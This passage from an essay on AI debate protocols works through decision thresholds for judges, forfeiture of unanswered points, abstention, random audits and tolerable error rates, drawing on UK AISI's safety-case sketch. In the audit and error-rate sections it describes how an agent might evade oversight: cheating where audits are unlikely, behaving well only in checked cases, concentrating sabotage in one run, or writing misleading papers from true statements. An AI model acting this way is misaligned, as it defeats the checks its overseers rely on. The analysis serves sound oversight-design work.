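For an AI report, the costs of the two possible mistakes can settle this. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a flawed report and *R* the cost of rejecting a sound one. If *p* is the probability that the report is flawed, accepting it has an expected cost of *pA* and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. The judge should reject the report when

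*p* > *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If accepting a flawed report is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the judge should reject a report when the probability that it is flawed exceeds 50%. If accepting a flawed report is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, so the agent carries a heavy burden of proof.

This can reverse the conclusion about deference. If errors are independent and the accuracies are still 85% and 70%, the chance of a flaw depends on the two verdicts as follows.

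| First judge | Reviewer | Chance that the report is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 7% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 29% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 71% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 93% |

If accepting a flawed report is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best policy is to follow the first judge in every row. If it is nine times as bad (a threshold of 10%), the best policy is to accept a report only if both judges accept it. The policy changes at a ratio of about 2.4. At nine to one, a reviewer who forms a probability should overturn an acceptance if they are at least 39% confident that the report is flawed, compared with 85% when the errors are equally bad. To overturn a rejection, they should be at least 98% confident that the report is sound.

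Deferring to whoever read more is good advice only when accepting a bad report is about as harmful as rejecting a good one. When accepting a bad report could do serious harm, even a reviewer who is usually less accurate should have something close to a veto.

The burden can also differ from issue to issue. The agent ran the analyses, so it could be required to list every one, while the critic would have to show that the list misdescribes a particular run.

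### Points that nobody answered

Courts often treat an argument as lost if a party fails to raise it at the right time, which lawyers call forfeiture. This makes parties present their whole case to the trial judge and spares the appeals court from searching for arguments. The rule has exceptions. Storm mentions a case in which the Illinois Supreme Court overlooked a forfeiture to keep the law sound and consistent.

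The simplest rule would treat every unanswered accusation as true. Whether this is sensible depends on how easy the accusation was to answer. Suppose the judge thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that guilty agents leave such accusations unanswered 80% of the time. If innocent agents are silent only 5% of the time, silence raises the probability of guilt to 94%. If a tight word limit leaves innocent agents silent 40% of the time, silence raises the probability only to 67%. The judge should therefore treat an unanswered point as conceded only if it was specific and the other side had enough room to reply.

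Treating a missed point as forfeited is harder to defend when the critic is the one who missed it. In a lawsuit, the party who forfeits an argument usually bears the loss. If a critic fails to mention a dangerous error, the loss falls on the user or the public, who had no say in the debate. A reviewer who notices the error should be free to act on it. The rule is less troubling during training, where the main effect of a forfeited point is a lower reward for the debater who missed it.

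### Declining to decide

The reviewer could also abstain, either by sending the case for a full reading or by giving no verdict. Suppose a full reading is right 95% of the time, and one wrong verdict is as bad as the effort of five full readings. A full reading is then worth doing only if it cuts the chance of error by more than 20 percentage points. That makes it worthwhile when the two judges disagree, because the chance of error falls from 29% to 5%, but not when they agree, because it falls only from 7% to 5%.

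In prover-estimator debate, an argument that is too unstable gets no answer. Marie Buhl and colleagues point out in UK AISI's 2025 safety-case sketch that this keeps the protocol safe on unstable questions but makes it useful only for stable ones. If most important questions were unstable, developers would be tempted to act without an answer.

Abstention also gives an agent with a bad report a reason to make the case look undecidable, since it would rather have no verdict than a rejection. To prevent this, the report should not be released when the judge abstains. The agent could get a reward between those for acceptance and rejection, but the developer should watch whether abstentions become more common during training.

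### Random full readings

Checking only disputed cases misses mistakes that both judges share. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of complete records, including ones where the judges agreed. If the first judge is right about 85% of the time, a sample of 200 records would measure its accuracy to within about five percentage points. The readers should not know the earlier verdicts, or they may defer to them as well.

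Reading random cases in full also provides a better training signal for the first judge. If the developer rewards the judge whenever the reviewer upholds its verdict, it will learn to predict what someone who has read only a short summary will approve. It might then accept a bad report because the flaw won't show in a two-page summary. Rewards based on full readings would favour verdicts that are right about the whole record.

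If the developer rarely reads records in full, it needs large penalties to discourage cheating. Suppose it reads 5% of records in full and a full reading detects cheating 90% of the time. An agent that cheats then has a 4.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be more than 21 times what the agent gains by cheating unnoticed. In training, the developer can give extra weight to the cases that somebody read in full. The agent must also be unable to predict which cases these will be, or it could behave well in those and cheat in the rest.

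The main difficulty is the time that reading takes. At 650 hours for a run like the one in *Transect*, even ten full readings would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Reading random stretches is faster but would probably miss a single bad step. Planting known flaws in real logs avoids most of the reading because the developer already knows where the flaws are. However, this test only measures how well the first judge detects flaws that people thought of planting, which may be easier to find than those a capable agent would hide.

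### How much error is tolerable

No combination of these rules removes every mistake, so it also matters how much harm the remaining mistakes can do. UK AISI's sketch sets out how a developer might argue that an agent trained by debate is safe even though it is sometimes wrong. In its main scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The agent's research questions don't involve value judgments.

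The argument depends on four conditions. Training must teach the agent to play the debate game well. Playing well must mean giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use must keep that fraction low. The agent must also be used in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad decisions can't do much damage. They assume that each remaining error is the worst the agent could manage, then ask how many it would need to cause an unacceptable outcome.

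Suppose sabotaging a paper takes at least ten bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and its errors are independent. The chance of ten or more bad actions in one run is about one in ten million if 0.1% of its actions are bad, and 54% if 1% are. The tolerable error rate therefore depends heavily on how many bad actions sabotage requires, which is hard to know. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an agent that wanted to do harm could behave perfectly in most runs and save its bad actions for one.

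The company further checks the finished paper by having a version of the model, trained for checking, debate it several times. It uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate wrongly passes a flawed paper 15% of the time and the errors are independent, three debates let through only 0.3% of flawed papers. If each debate passes a sound paper 85% of the time, three debates also block 39% of sound papers. But if 5% of flawed papers have flaws that every debate misses, at least 5% of flawed papers will get through, however many times the company repeats the check.

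Buhl and colleagues treat human error the same way. They expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training and worry mainly about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can exploit. They also acknowledge that their checks might miss a misleading paper whose statements are all true, which is what the research agent in the running example would write.

The argument doesn't extend to high-stakes settings, where one mistake could be a disaster and retraining would come too late. Even for low stakes, Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques make the argument strong. Full readings could not easily make up for that weakness. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad, a developer would need to check about 3,000 random actions and find nothing wrong, and judging a single action may require reading much of the record around it.
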